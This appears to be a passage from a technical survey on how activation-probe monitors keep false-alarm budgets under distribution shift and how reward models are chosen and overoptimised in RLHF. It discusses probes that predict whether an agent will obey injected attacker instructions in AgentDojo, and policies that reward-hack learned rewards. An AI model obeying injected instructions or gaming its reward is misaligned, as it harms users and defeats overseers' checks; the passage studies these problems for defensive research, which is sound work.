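The Gemini tests contain a large shift of this kind. At a single threshold, the moving-average linear probe raised false alarms on 1.0% of short ordinary prompts, 13.6% of long harmless prompts and 75.4% of harmless conversations about cybersecurity. These rates alone do not show whether a higher threshold would have separated long attacks from long harmless prompts.

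A probe may detect little on new data even with the right threshold for that data. At a 1% false-alarm rate on each dataset, Bajwa and Poesio's attention probe for high-stakes situations detected 94.4% of them on the training distribution and 7.3% after the shift. Its AUROC fell only from 0.996 to 0.755. AUROC averages over all false-alarm rates, most of which are too high for any monitor to use. For sycophancy on shifted data, two probes had similar AUROCs of 0.879 and 0.861, but at a 1% false-alarm rate one detected 20% of cases and the other 5%.

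### Keeping to a false-alarm budget

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested complete alarm rules. Gao set each rule's threshold on separate calibration data so that, with 95% confidence, the true false-alarm rate would stay within the rule's budget. The first test was to detect high-stakes requests. The table gives results for a 5% budget.

| Monitor | AUROC | False alarms on test data | Detected |
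|---|---|---|---|
| Text features only | 0.940 | 0.3% | 38% |
| Activations only | 0.945 | 1.0% | 50% |
| Both combined | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64% |

The AUROCs differ by less than 0.02, but the detection rates differ by 26 points. The combined monitor missed more than a third of high-stakes requests despite its AUROC of 0.957. One reason is that the threshold was stricter than the false-alarm budget required, since actual false alarms stayed below 1%. The rule set the threshold at the highest score among the harmless calibration examples, and there were only 69 of them.

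The threshold has to be this strict with so few examples. Suppose it is the highest of $m$ independent harmless scores. The true false-alarm rate exceeds the budget $\alpha$ only if all $m$ scores fall in the lower $1-\alpha$ of the distribution, which has probability $(1-\alpha)^m$. To keep that probability below 5%, a developer needs at least 59 harmless examples for a 5% budget, 299 for a 1% budget, and 2,995 for a 0.1% budget. In a fourth test, on an agent that uses a web browser, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases, so could not set a threshold for either a 5% or a 10% budget, although the probe had an AUROC of 0.874.

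The guarantee also requires calibration and deployment examples to come from the same distribution. This condition failed in a test on AgentDojo, an environment where a tool returns text that tries to make an AI agent carry out an attacker's instructions. The probe reads the agent's activations just after the agent receives the text and predicts whether it will obey. With a false-alarm budget of 10%, the probe raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases (18.7%) and the combined monitor in 15 (20%). If the distributions had matched, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.2%. The two sets came from the same environment and differed in the users' tasks, so a modest change was enough to push false alarms over the budget.

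The false alarm rate also depends on what counts as one case. In AgentDojo, Gao let the agent attempt each case ten times and counted a false alarm if any safe attempt triggered one. If each attempt has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one in ten attempts is $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$. With 20 attempts, it is about 64%. A developer who calibrates on single attempts but pays for a review whenever any attempt at a task triggers an alarm would badly underestimate the cost.

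Selecting by AUROC can also favor the worse probe for a given alarm rule. In the second of the four tests, which predicts whether a language model will refuse a request, Gao retrained a probe to rank well at false-alarm rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget its detection rate rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and its false-alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Selecting by AUROC would therefore have rejected the better probe for that budget. The result was exploratory and came from test data that Gao had already inspected. A version for the 5% budget lowered detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

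## How optimising a reward model changes the data it is judged on

Because of policy-induced shift, a reward model helps to create its own deployment distribution. Each candidate leads to a different policy, so no single distribution $Q$ serves for all of them. A developer can still compare candidates by the true reward of the policies they produce. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected true reward of policy $\pi$, and $\pi_j$ is the policy trained against candidate $j$, the selection regret becomes

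$$\max_j J(\pi_j) - J(\pi_{\hat\jmath}) .$$

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls it reward hacking when a policy reaches high predicted reward without correspondingly high true reward. This can happen even when the reward model fits its preference data well.

### The policy that a reward model produces

Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the trained policy $\pi$ close to the policy it started from, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses from $\pi$. The training objective is

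$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Now define $\pi_\beta \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$. The objective equals a constant minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$, so the best policy is $\pi_\beta$ itself. It multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that scores one point above another becomes $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times more likely relative to it than before.

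Real training only approximates this policy. A simpler alternative is best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score.

### The linear Gaussian case

Suppose that the learned reward is $r = w^\top\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is a vector of features of the response, and that $\varphi\sim N(\mu,\Sigma)$ under the reference policy. Multiplying this normal density by $\exp(w^\top\varphi/\beta)$ and completing the square gives another normal density with the same covariance:

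$$\varphi \sim N\!\left(\mu + \frac{\Sigma w}{\beta},\; \Sigma\right), \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \frac{w^\top\Sigma w}{2\beta^2} .$$

Optimisation shifts the mean by $\Sigma w/\beta$ and changes nothing else. Features that vary a lot under the reference policy, or correlate with such features, move the furthest.

Let the true reward be $w_*^\top\varphi$, with standard deviation $\sigma_*$ under the reference policy. The true gain is then $w_*^\top\Sigma w/\beta$. Fixing the KL divergence at $K$ and solving for $\beta$ gives

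$$J(\pi_\beta) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sqrt{2K}\,\sigma_*\,\rho, \qquad \rho = \frac{w_*^\top\Sigma w}{\sqrt{(w^\top\Sigma w)(w_*^\top\Sigma w_*)}} .$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the learned and the true reward over responses from the reference policy. A perfect reward model has $\rho = 1$, so $\rho$ is the share of the attainable gain that a candidate achieves. Best-of-$n$ sampling gives the same ranking of the candidates. The gain in true reward is then $\rho\sigma_*$ times the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal variables, which is about 1.77 for $n = 16$.

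Held-out accuracy depends on $\rho$ too. For two responses from the reference policy, the differences in learned and true reward are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$. They have the same sign with probability

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\arccos\rho}{\pi},$$

assuming that the judge always prefers the response with the higher true reward.

| Pairwise accuracy | Share of the attainable gain |
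|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 |
| 70% | 0.59 |
| 80% | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.95 |

Because accuracy rises with $\rho$, the candidate with the highest accuracy also produces the best policy. Judges who make more mistakes on close pairs, as in the Bradley–Terry model, lower the accuracy of good candidates but do not change their order.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) studies a special case in which the learned reward is the true reward plus independent normal noise. It computes accuracy by numerically evaluating an integral that equals the formula above. It also measures overoptimisation by the ratio of true to learned reward under the optimised policy, which is $\rho^2$ here. At 80% accuracy this ratio is 0.65, so about a third of the apparent gain is not real.

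The ranking holds at equal KL divergence but not at equal $\beta$. Doubling all of a reward model's weights leaves its accuracy unchanged, but at the same $\beta$ it doubles the true gain and quadruples the divergence. A developer who trains with the same $\beta$ for every candidate may therefore favour the reward model with the largest scores.

In this setting, policy-induced shift does not harm selection. The covariance stays the same, so each reward model is exactly as accurate on pairs from the optimised policy as on pairs from the reference policy. The true gain also keeps growing with $\sqrt K$ whenever $\rho$ is positive. Held-out accuracy stops being a useful guide only when an assumption fails, and two failures are particularly likely: the comparisons may come from another source, or the true reward may not be linear in the features.

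### Comparisons from another source

Preference datasets often contain filtered responses or responses from other language models. In an example with three uncorrelated features, the true reward is the first feature, so $w_* = (1,0,0)$. The features have variances $(1, 0.01, 1)$ in the validation comparisons, perhaps because the second feature is length and paired responses have nearly equal lengths. Under the reference policy, all three variances are 1.

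| Reward model | Accuracy in validation | Accuracy under the policy | True gain at KL = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 0) | 93.7% | 64.8% | 0.89 |
| (1, 0, 0.4) | 87.9% | 87.9% | 1.86 |

A perfect reward model would gain 2.00. The developer picks the first candidate because lengths vary too little for its large error on length to matter much. Training against it then uses most of the allowed divergence to make responses longer. The second candidate would have produced roughly twice the true gain, so the selection regret is 0.96.

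As the Mahalanobis cosine showed for probes, agreement between two linear scores depends on the covariance used to measure it. Reward models have a further problem, because optimisation pushes the policy's outputs along the feature that is scored wrongly. A monitor's inputs might happen to vary little in length, but a policy trained on these scores will exploit an error in the weight on length wherever the reference policy's outputs vary in length.

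Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, analyse a more extreme form, in which a learned linear reward is wrong only in directions outside typical data. They correct each response's score by subtracting a measure of how unusual the response is. Under strong assumptions, they prove that best-of-$n$ selection with the corrected score achieves higher true reward than ordinary best-of-$n$, by a margin that grows at least like $\sqrt{\ln n}$.

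### When the true reward is not linear

In practice, more optimisation often makes results worse, although the linear Gaussian formula predicts that it never does. When Yu and colleagues used a reward model to pick among a language model's answers to school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at 512 answers per problem.

A single feature is enough to reproduce such a fall. Let $x$ measure the length of a response, with $x\sim N(0,1)$ under the reference policy, and let the true reward be $x - 0.2x^2$. The true reward rises with length until $x = 2.5$ and then falls. Reward model A uses $x$ as its score. It ranks two responses wrongly only if $x_1 + x_2 > 5$, so its accuracy on pairs from the reference policy is 99.98%.

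Optimising against reward model A shifts the mean of $x$ to $m = \sqrt{2K}$, and the true gain is $m - 0.2m^2$. Reward model B scores a response by $x + 2u$, where $u$ is an irrelevant feature with variance 1, and its accuracy is 64.8%. When B is optimised, most of the divergence comes from shifting $u$, so the mean of $x$ moves only 45% as far as under A.

| KL divergence | A's accuracy on its own policy's pairs | True gain with A | True gain with B |
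|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.98% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 76% | 1.20 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 9% | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 12.5 | 0.02% | 0.00 | 1.24 |

Up to a divergence of about 6, A, the more accurate model, produces the better policy. Beyond that, B does, although neither reward model has changed. The true gain with A peaks at a divergence of 3.1, where A's accuracy on its own policy's responses reaches 50%. B reaches the same peak of 1.25, but only at a divergence of 15.6. A developer who knew when to stop optimising would therefore still prefer A, but a developer can't choose between the models on validation accuracy without also knowing how strongly the policy will be optimised.

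Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, as optimisation strengthens, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. The theorem covers best-of-$n$ and the exponential policy $\pi_\beta$, and would let a developer look for a single best stopping point.

The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, which is too general. Suppose learned scores are uniform between 0 and 1 under the reference policy. The true reward equals the score below 0.9, drops to 0 between 0.9 and 0.99, and is 1 above that. For $1/\beta$ equal to 0, 5, 30 and 1,000, the expected true reward is 0.415, 0.478, 0.302 and 1.000, so it changes direction twice. The conclusion does hold if the true reward, as a function of the learned score, changes direction at most once.

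### What a correlation guarantees without linearity

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) ask how much a correlation between the learned and true rewards under the reference policy can guarantee if the true reward may have any form. They call a learned reward useful if this correlation, $\rho$, is positive, and they define reward hacking as training that leaves the true reward below that of the reference policy. Their lower bound on the gain in true reward subtracts a term that grows with the $\chi^2$ divergence, the variance of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ under the reference policy.

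Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, find the exact worst case. Scale both rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and write the true reward as $\rho$ times the learned reward plus $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times a remainder $U$ that is uncorrelated with it. If the policy raises the learned reward by $g$, the average of $U$ can fall to $-\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$ but no lower. Therefore

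$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \rho\,g - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2} .$$

For the Gaussian policy, $g = \sqrt{2K}$ and $\chi^2 = e^{2K} - 1$. The next table compares the gain under a linear true reward with the worst-case gain, both at a correlation of 0.9 and measured in standard deviations of the true reward.

| KL divergence | Linear true reward | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
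| 1 | 1.27 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 1.80 | −1.27 |
| 4 | 2.55 | −21.2 |

Without the linearity assumption, the guarantee disappears before the divergence reaches 2. In the worst case, the true reward resembles the learned one on typical responses but is much lower on those the optimised policy prefers. Real rewards are surely less extreme, but correlation alone cannot rule out this case, however many comparisons are drawn from the reference policy. The bound also requires that the reference policy could have produced every response the new policy produces, because the correlation does not measure agreement on responses the reference policy never produces.

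Laidlaw and colleagues observed the breakdown in a language model, using a larger reward model as a substitute for the true reward. The true reward started at 16.37 and fell to 9.16 after training without a penalty. It rose to 16.81 after training with the best KL penalty and to 16.94 with the best $\chi^2$ penalty.

### Low error and high regret

A reward model's average error gives no better guarantee than its correlation. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) showed that, under distribution shift, a reward model with small training error can lead to a policy with large regret, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* summarises their result.

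For a single prompt, suppose that the true and learned rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the learned reward's average absolute error on the data distribution $D$ is at most $\varepsilon$.

- If some set of bad responses has probability at most $\varepsilon$ under $D$, low error permits a disaster. A learned reward can equal the true one everywhere else and give every bad response a score of 1. Its average error is still at most $\varepsilon$, yet a policy that maximises it may produce nothing but bad responses.
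- If every possible response has probability at least $d$ under $D$, the error on any one response is at most $\varepsilon/d$. The regret of the policy that maximises the learned reward is then at most $2\varepsilon/d$.

Low error thus guarantees low regret if the error is much smaller than $d$, the probability of the rarest response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, so $d$ is at most about $10^{-470}$ and no achievable error is small enough for the guarantee to apply.

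A KL penalty helps up to a point. Suppose one response in a million from the reference policy is bad, with a true reward of 0 and a learned reward of 2, while all other responses have a true and learned reward of 1. The average error is then two millionths.

| Penalty $\beta$ | Share of bad responses after optimisation | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.015% | 1.000 |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 0.978 |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 0.002 |

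Halving the penalty $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.05 takes bad responses from a small share of the optimised policy's output to almost all of it. They become the majority once $\beta$ falls below about 0.072, where $e^{1/\beta}$ exceeds one million. A validation set of 10,000 responses from the reference policy would have only about a 1% chance of containing a bad response.

### Measuring error where the policy goes

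Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, derive a bound that uses the error on a distribution closer to the optimised policy. Let $r^*$ be the true reward, $\hat r$ the learned one, and $\nu$ the distribution on which the error counts. Their lemma compares the policy $\pi_\beta$ built from $r^*$ with the one built from $\hat r$:

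$$\text{loss of true reward} \;\le\; \frac{2M}{\beta}\; \mathcal{D}\; \min_c \|\hat r - r^* - c\|_{\nu},$$

where $M$ is the largest absolute true reward and $\|\cdot\|_\nu$ is the root-mean-square error on $\nu$. The constant $c$ appears because adding a number to every score does not change the policy. The factor $\mathcal D$ measures how well $\nu$ covers the policies that lie between the two being compared. To obtain the bound, Higuchi and colleagues change the true reward gradually into the learned one and add up the effect on the policy's value.

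If $\nu$ is the reference distribution, $\mathcal D$ can be very large. In the linear Gaussian case, the density ratio of a policy at divergence $K$ has a root mean square of $e^K$, which is 148 at $K = 5$ and about 22,000 at $K = 10$. The same validation error then gives a much weaker guarantee about the policy.

The remedy is to give more weight to examples with high reward when fitting the model. Higuchi and colleagues analyse this for a "single-index" reward, which is an unknown polynomial of a Gaussian input's projection onto one hidden direction. They train a two-layer network to learn the direction, then fit its output layer by weighted ridge regression. They consider weights of $e^{y/\beta}$, where $y$ is the observed reward, and weights based on the score of an earlier, imperfect reward model.

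A lower $\beta$ lets the policy get closer to the best responses but makes the fit harder. Suppose the true reward has a simple quadratic peak and $\mathcal D$ stays the same. With weights from observed rewards, halving $\beta$ multiplies the sampling error in the bound by about 2.6. That error shrinks only with the fourth root of the sample size, so keeping it constant takes about 45 times as many examples. Weights from an imperfect earlier reward model add another factor, because they may concentrate the fit on a small region that this model wrongly scores highly.

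Higuchi and colleagues therefore recommend that developers find the values of $\beta$ that keep the learning error tolerable with the data available, and choose the one that best matches the intended policy. They also find that $\beta$ should not be too low while the network is still learning the hidden direction, because training would then concentrate on a few misleading examples with high rewards. The analysis assumes Gaussian inputs, exact policy optimisation, and numerical rewards rather than comparisons, so the rates are better treated as a reason for caution about low $\beta$ than as a guide to choosing it for language models.

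### Correcting the reward model without new labels

In the length example, a linear reward fitted to the reference policy's responses has a positive slope. A linear reward fitted by least squares to responses from a policy with mean $m$ would have a slope of $1 - 0.4m$, which is zero at the peak of the true reward and negative beyond it. A developer who refitted the reward model as the policy moved would stop near that peak, but collecting new comparisons takes time and money.

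*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling*, by Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, obtains the refit from the old comparisons by weighting them. If $\pi_1$ is the policy that produced the responses and $\pi_i$ is the current one, the weight of a comparison between $y^+$ and $y^-$ for the prompt $x$ is

$$\frac{\pi_i(y^+\mid x)\,\pi_i(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_1(y^+\mid x)\,\pi_1(y^-\mid x)} .$$

People's preferences within a given pair do not depend on which policy generated it, so the preference probabilities cancel in the weights. The weighted average loss on old comparisons therefore has the same expected value as the unweighted average loss on new ones.

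The correction matters only if the reward model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces human preferences. If some setting did, it would minimise the loss under both policies. Under misspecification the two minimisers differ, and more comparisons from $\pi_1$ bring the unweighted fit closer to the minimiser for $\pi_1$ instead of the one we need. The paper proves that the weighted fit approaches the minimiser we need, with an error bound proportional to the largest weight $W$. A tenfold increase in $W$ requires a hundred times as many comparisons to keep the sampling part of the bound constant.

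The weights can get very uneven. In the linear Gaussian case, $n$ weighted comparisons at a divergence of $K$ carry about as much information as $n\,e^{-4K}$ unweighted ones. The experiments used 278,496 comparisons, which would carry about as much information as 93 unweighted ones at a divergence of 2 and less than one at a divergence of 5.

Refitting after every policy update would also take too much computation, so the algorithm works in rounds:

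1. Compute the weights of all comparisons under the current policy.
2. Fit a new reward model to the weighted comparisons.
3. Train the policy against it for a fixed number of steps, with a KL penalty toward the policy from the previous round instead of the original one.
4. Reset the optimiser and the network that predicts future reward, then start the next round.

The first round is ordinary training, since all weights equal 1. In a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a very small reward network, the policy came close to the optimum in three rounds, while ordinary training stalled.

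For language models, a large reward model replaced human judges, both for labelling the comparisons and for the final evaluation. The table gives the share of prompts on which this reward model preferred the trained model's response to a reference response from the dataset.

| Model and task | Ordinary training | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
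| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The gains were large for summaries and small for chat. They do not seem to depend on the judge, since the win rate for summaries also rose, from 57.0% to 70.4%, with GPT-4.1 nano as both labeller and evaluator. Training took 653 minutes instead of 549.

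It is much less clear that the weighting caused these gains. To control the variance, the researchers replaced the denominator of each weight with a mixture of the two policies' probabilities, then raised the weight to the power 0.001. No weight could then exceed 1.0023, and a comparison $e^{100}$ times less likely under the new policy than under the old one still had a weight of about 0.90. Each round's reward model therefore trained on nearly the same loss as the first.

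The ablations, all on Pythia 1B with one random seed, also suggest that much of the improvement came from moving the KL penalty to a more recent policy. Ordinary training won 59.6% of comparisons. Moving the penalty while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% in two rounds and 71.7% in three, so moving the penalty accounts for about two thirds of the gain after three rounds. Weakening the original penalty alone did not match the full method.

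The remaining few points could come from the weights, the retraining itself or chance. A newly trained reward model makes somewhat different mistakes, which would stop the policy from exploiting the same ones for the whole run, and there was no ablation with retraining but no weights. The win rate was 74.3% with a power of 0.001, 70.0% with 0.003 and 74.3% with 0.01, which looks more like noise than a trend.

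The method also requires the probability of every response under the policy that produced it. Developers have these probabilities for their own models' responses but usually lack them for public preference data, where the responses may come from many models and people. A developer who weighted held-out comparisons to choose between reward models would also need these probabilities and would face the same uneven weights.

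## Whether held-out accuracy picks the better reward model

Fully testing a reward model requires training a language model against it and evaluating the result. Few developers have the resources to do this for every candidate, so they usually compare reward models by accuracy on a fixed set of labelled responses. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that it was still unclear whether this accuracy predicts how well the trained language model performs. Also in 2024, in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues measured 12 metrics across 12 domains and released the first reward-model benchmark linked to people's preferences between the resulting language models. Some later experiments give enough detail to calculate the selection regret.

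### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts on factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. In most domains, the reward model has to score one good response above three bad ones, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. About 70% of the prompts are unreleased questions from real users, which lowers the risk of overlap with the tests used to evaluate the final language model.

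To test whether the benchmark predicts results in best-of-16 sampling, Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average result of its chosen responses on seven tests was 0.87. This figure depends partly on the language model. They picked a weaker one because stronger ones gave more correct responses among the 16, which made the choice of reward model matter less.

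They also trained Tulu 3 8B SFT against 17 of the reward models with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Before PPO, Tulu 3 8B SFT averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 sound ones, matched to the policy | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| 3 poor ones, matched to the policy | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
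| 2 trained on different prompts | 65.8 to 67.1 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| 3 built on a different model | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

Among the nine sound and matched reward models, the benchmark score made almost no difference to the PPO result. Their policies all scored close to the 60.3 of a Tulu model trained directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. For each reward model, Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from several training settings, which probably narrows the differences.

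The reward model with the highest RewardBench 2 score, 72.6, was also the best of the 17 at best-of-16 sampling, so choosing it for that purpose has zero regret. With PPO it raised the policy's score only from 54.1 to 54.5, so choosing it for PPO has a regret of 6.2 points. Choosing by RM-Bench, the original RewardBench or the correctness part of Frick and colleagues' benchmark would have led to a similar mistake. The top scorer on each was one of the three reward models built on a different model, with a regret of 4.3 to 6.2 points. If the developer had considered only the nine matched reward models, choosing by RewardBench 2 would have had a regret of 0.9 points.

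The published scores also show how much a correlation depends on the list of candidates:

| Candidates | Correlation with best-of-16 | Correlation with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 9 sound, matched | 0.71 | −0.26 |
| The same 9 and the 3 poor ones | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| The same 9 and the 5 mismatched ones | 0.65 | −0.72 |

With nine candidates, a correlation of −0.26 is indistinguishable from zero. Adding three deliberately bad reward models, which the researchers trained on reversed preferences, makes the benchmark appear to predict PPO results very well.

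### The cost of a mismatch

The three reward models in the last group started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. That model and Tulu 3 8B SFT both descend from Llama 3.1 8B, so even a close relative of the policy was a poor starting point. The other two mismatched reward models lost less. They started from Tulu 3 8B SFT but were trained only on a different preference dataset, Skywork, whose prompts differ from those used in PPO. The gap for the Llama-based reward models remained when Malik and colleagues weakened the KL penalty.

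One possible reason is that reward models favour responses from their own base model. Malik and colleagues found a slight preference of this kind when they compared how reward models ranked eight language models' responses to 977 prompts. But the Llama-based reward models were also the best of the 17 at choosing among Tulu's responses in best-of-16 sampling. They could apparently rank the policy's responses before it was trained, so the problem probably arose during training. Policy-induced shift would cause this, though the experiment does not rule out other causes.

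Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the reward model itself.

### Accurate scores that lie too close together

A reward model can also rank every response correctly and still be a slow teacher. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain this with reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to a policy's responses to one prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between two independent responses:

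$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big] .$$

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reward variance depends on the distances between them.

The simplest case is a policy that gives each response $y$ its own adjustable parameter $\theta_y$, with $\pi(y)\propto e^{\theta_y}$. Write $\bar r$ for the policy's average score. Then

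$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]}{\partial\theta_y} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big).$$

The squared length of this gradient is $\sum_y\pi(y)^2(r(y)-\bar r)^2$, which is at most the reward variance. If the variance is close to zero, so is the gradient, and each training step changes the policy very little.

For example, suppose a policy gives a good response and an ordinary one about equally often, and a terrible one extremely rarely. One reward model scores the three responses 0.51, 0.49 and −1, and another scores them 1, 0 and −1. Both rank the responses correctly and use a similar range of scores. But the gradient for the good response is about 0.005 with the first reward model and 0.25 with the second, so training starts 50 times more slowly with the first.

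Theorem 1 of Razin and colleagues extends this to language models that generate text token by token. The training time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least a constant times $\mathrm{Var}^{-1/3}$, where $\mathrm{Var}$ is the average reward variance for the initial policy. A variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum time ten times longer. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the learned one. The proof shows that both the initial gradient and the higher derivatives are small, since a small gradient could otherwise grow quickly.

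Theorem 2 compares reward models for the simple policy with one parameter per response. For any initial policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes training arbitrarily slow because it gives nearly equal scores to all the likely responses. Another reward model ranks almost every pair wrongly but makes training fast, because it gives a high score to a single very good response. Under Theorem 3, one reward model may be much better than another for one initial policy and much worse for a different one, because each policy produces different responses. These theorems assume exact gradients and very small training steps.

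### Six reward models for one policy

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. They used ArmoRM, a strong existing reward model, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on preference pairs labelled by ArmoRM, varying the share of on-policy pairs, meaning pairs sampled from Pythia. The other pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses from other models. They made a sixth reward model by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing the order of the scores. They normalised all the reward models to the same scale.

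| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the learned reward models even raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself. But with longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned reward models, and could fall.

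After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with on-policy accuracy and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The average of reward variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from only six reward models, and the negative ones are largely due to the compressed reward, which has perfect accuracy but the lowest variance. Among the five ordinary reward models, variance and on-policy accuracy fall together, so it is impossible to tell from those five which matters more.

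They do show the risk of validating on responses that didn't come from the policy. A developer choosing among the five reward models by accuracy on UltraFeedback would pick the one trained without on-policy pairs, which scores 76.2% there but has the lowest accuracy of the five on the policy's own responses. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this combination were poor at training policies and tended to cause reward hacking.

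In another experiment, they trained several Pythia and Llama policies against four public reward models. The best reward model differed from policy to policy. The reward model with the lowest score on the original RewardBench had the highest reward variance for every policy. The scores it gave also rose the most during training, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise with them.

### Slow training and distribution shift

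An accurate reward model can perform worse than expected because of low reward variance or distribution shift, and the two need different remedies. Low variance is an optimisation problem that can occur even when the reward model ranks every response correctly on every distribution, and the policy may only need more training steps. Under distribution shift, the reward model ranks the deployed policy's responses wrongly, and more training can make the result worse.

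Comparing policies at equal KL divergence helps to distinguish slow optimisation from poor ranking of new responses. Razin and colleagues found that more accurate reward models typically reached a given true reward at a lower divergence. This agrees with the linear Gaussian case, where the gain at a fixed divergence depends only on the correlation between learned and true reward. If the more accurate reward model gives a lower true reward after the same number of steps but a higher one at the same divergence, slow optimisation is the likely cause. If it also gives a lower true reward at the same divergence, the developer has reason to suspect its ranking of the new responses.

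### Moving to another preference dataset

Le and colleagues measured the effect of distribution shift without training a policy. They used three datasets about helpful responses and three about harmless ones. For each dataset, they trained a small reward model, the weak teacher, on half the training data with its original labels, then used it to label the other half. They trained a larger reward model on the teacher's labels and tested it on the same dataset and, with no further training, on the other two datasets in the category. They ran the experiment for both a Llama and a Qwen model.

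They compared four ways of training the larger model. The naive method uses the teacher's labels as they are, and a second adds a term that rewards confident predictions. In the third, SEAM, the larger model writes reasons for each annotation before the teacher makes the final choice. The fourth, ANCHOR, is their own. The table shows pairwise accuracy for the Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, one of the helpfulness datasets.

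| Method | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Naive | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Confidence | 71.9% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| SEAM | 58.4% | 62.9% | 70.1% |
| ANCHOR | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |

SEAM scores 15.67 points below its weak teacher on HelpSteer3, but 9.95 points above it on Anthropic Helpful and 6.25 points above it on UltraFeedback. Any developer who selected on HelpSteer3 would reject SEAM. If the only options were SEAM and the first two methods, the developer would choose the naive method, with a regret of 8.5 points on Anthropic Helpful and 2.8 on UltraFeedback. If ANCHOR were also an option, the developer would choose it, and the regret would fall to 1.8 and 0 points, respectively.

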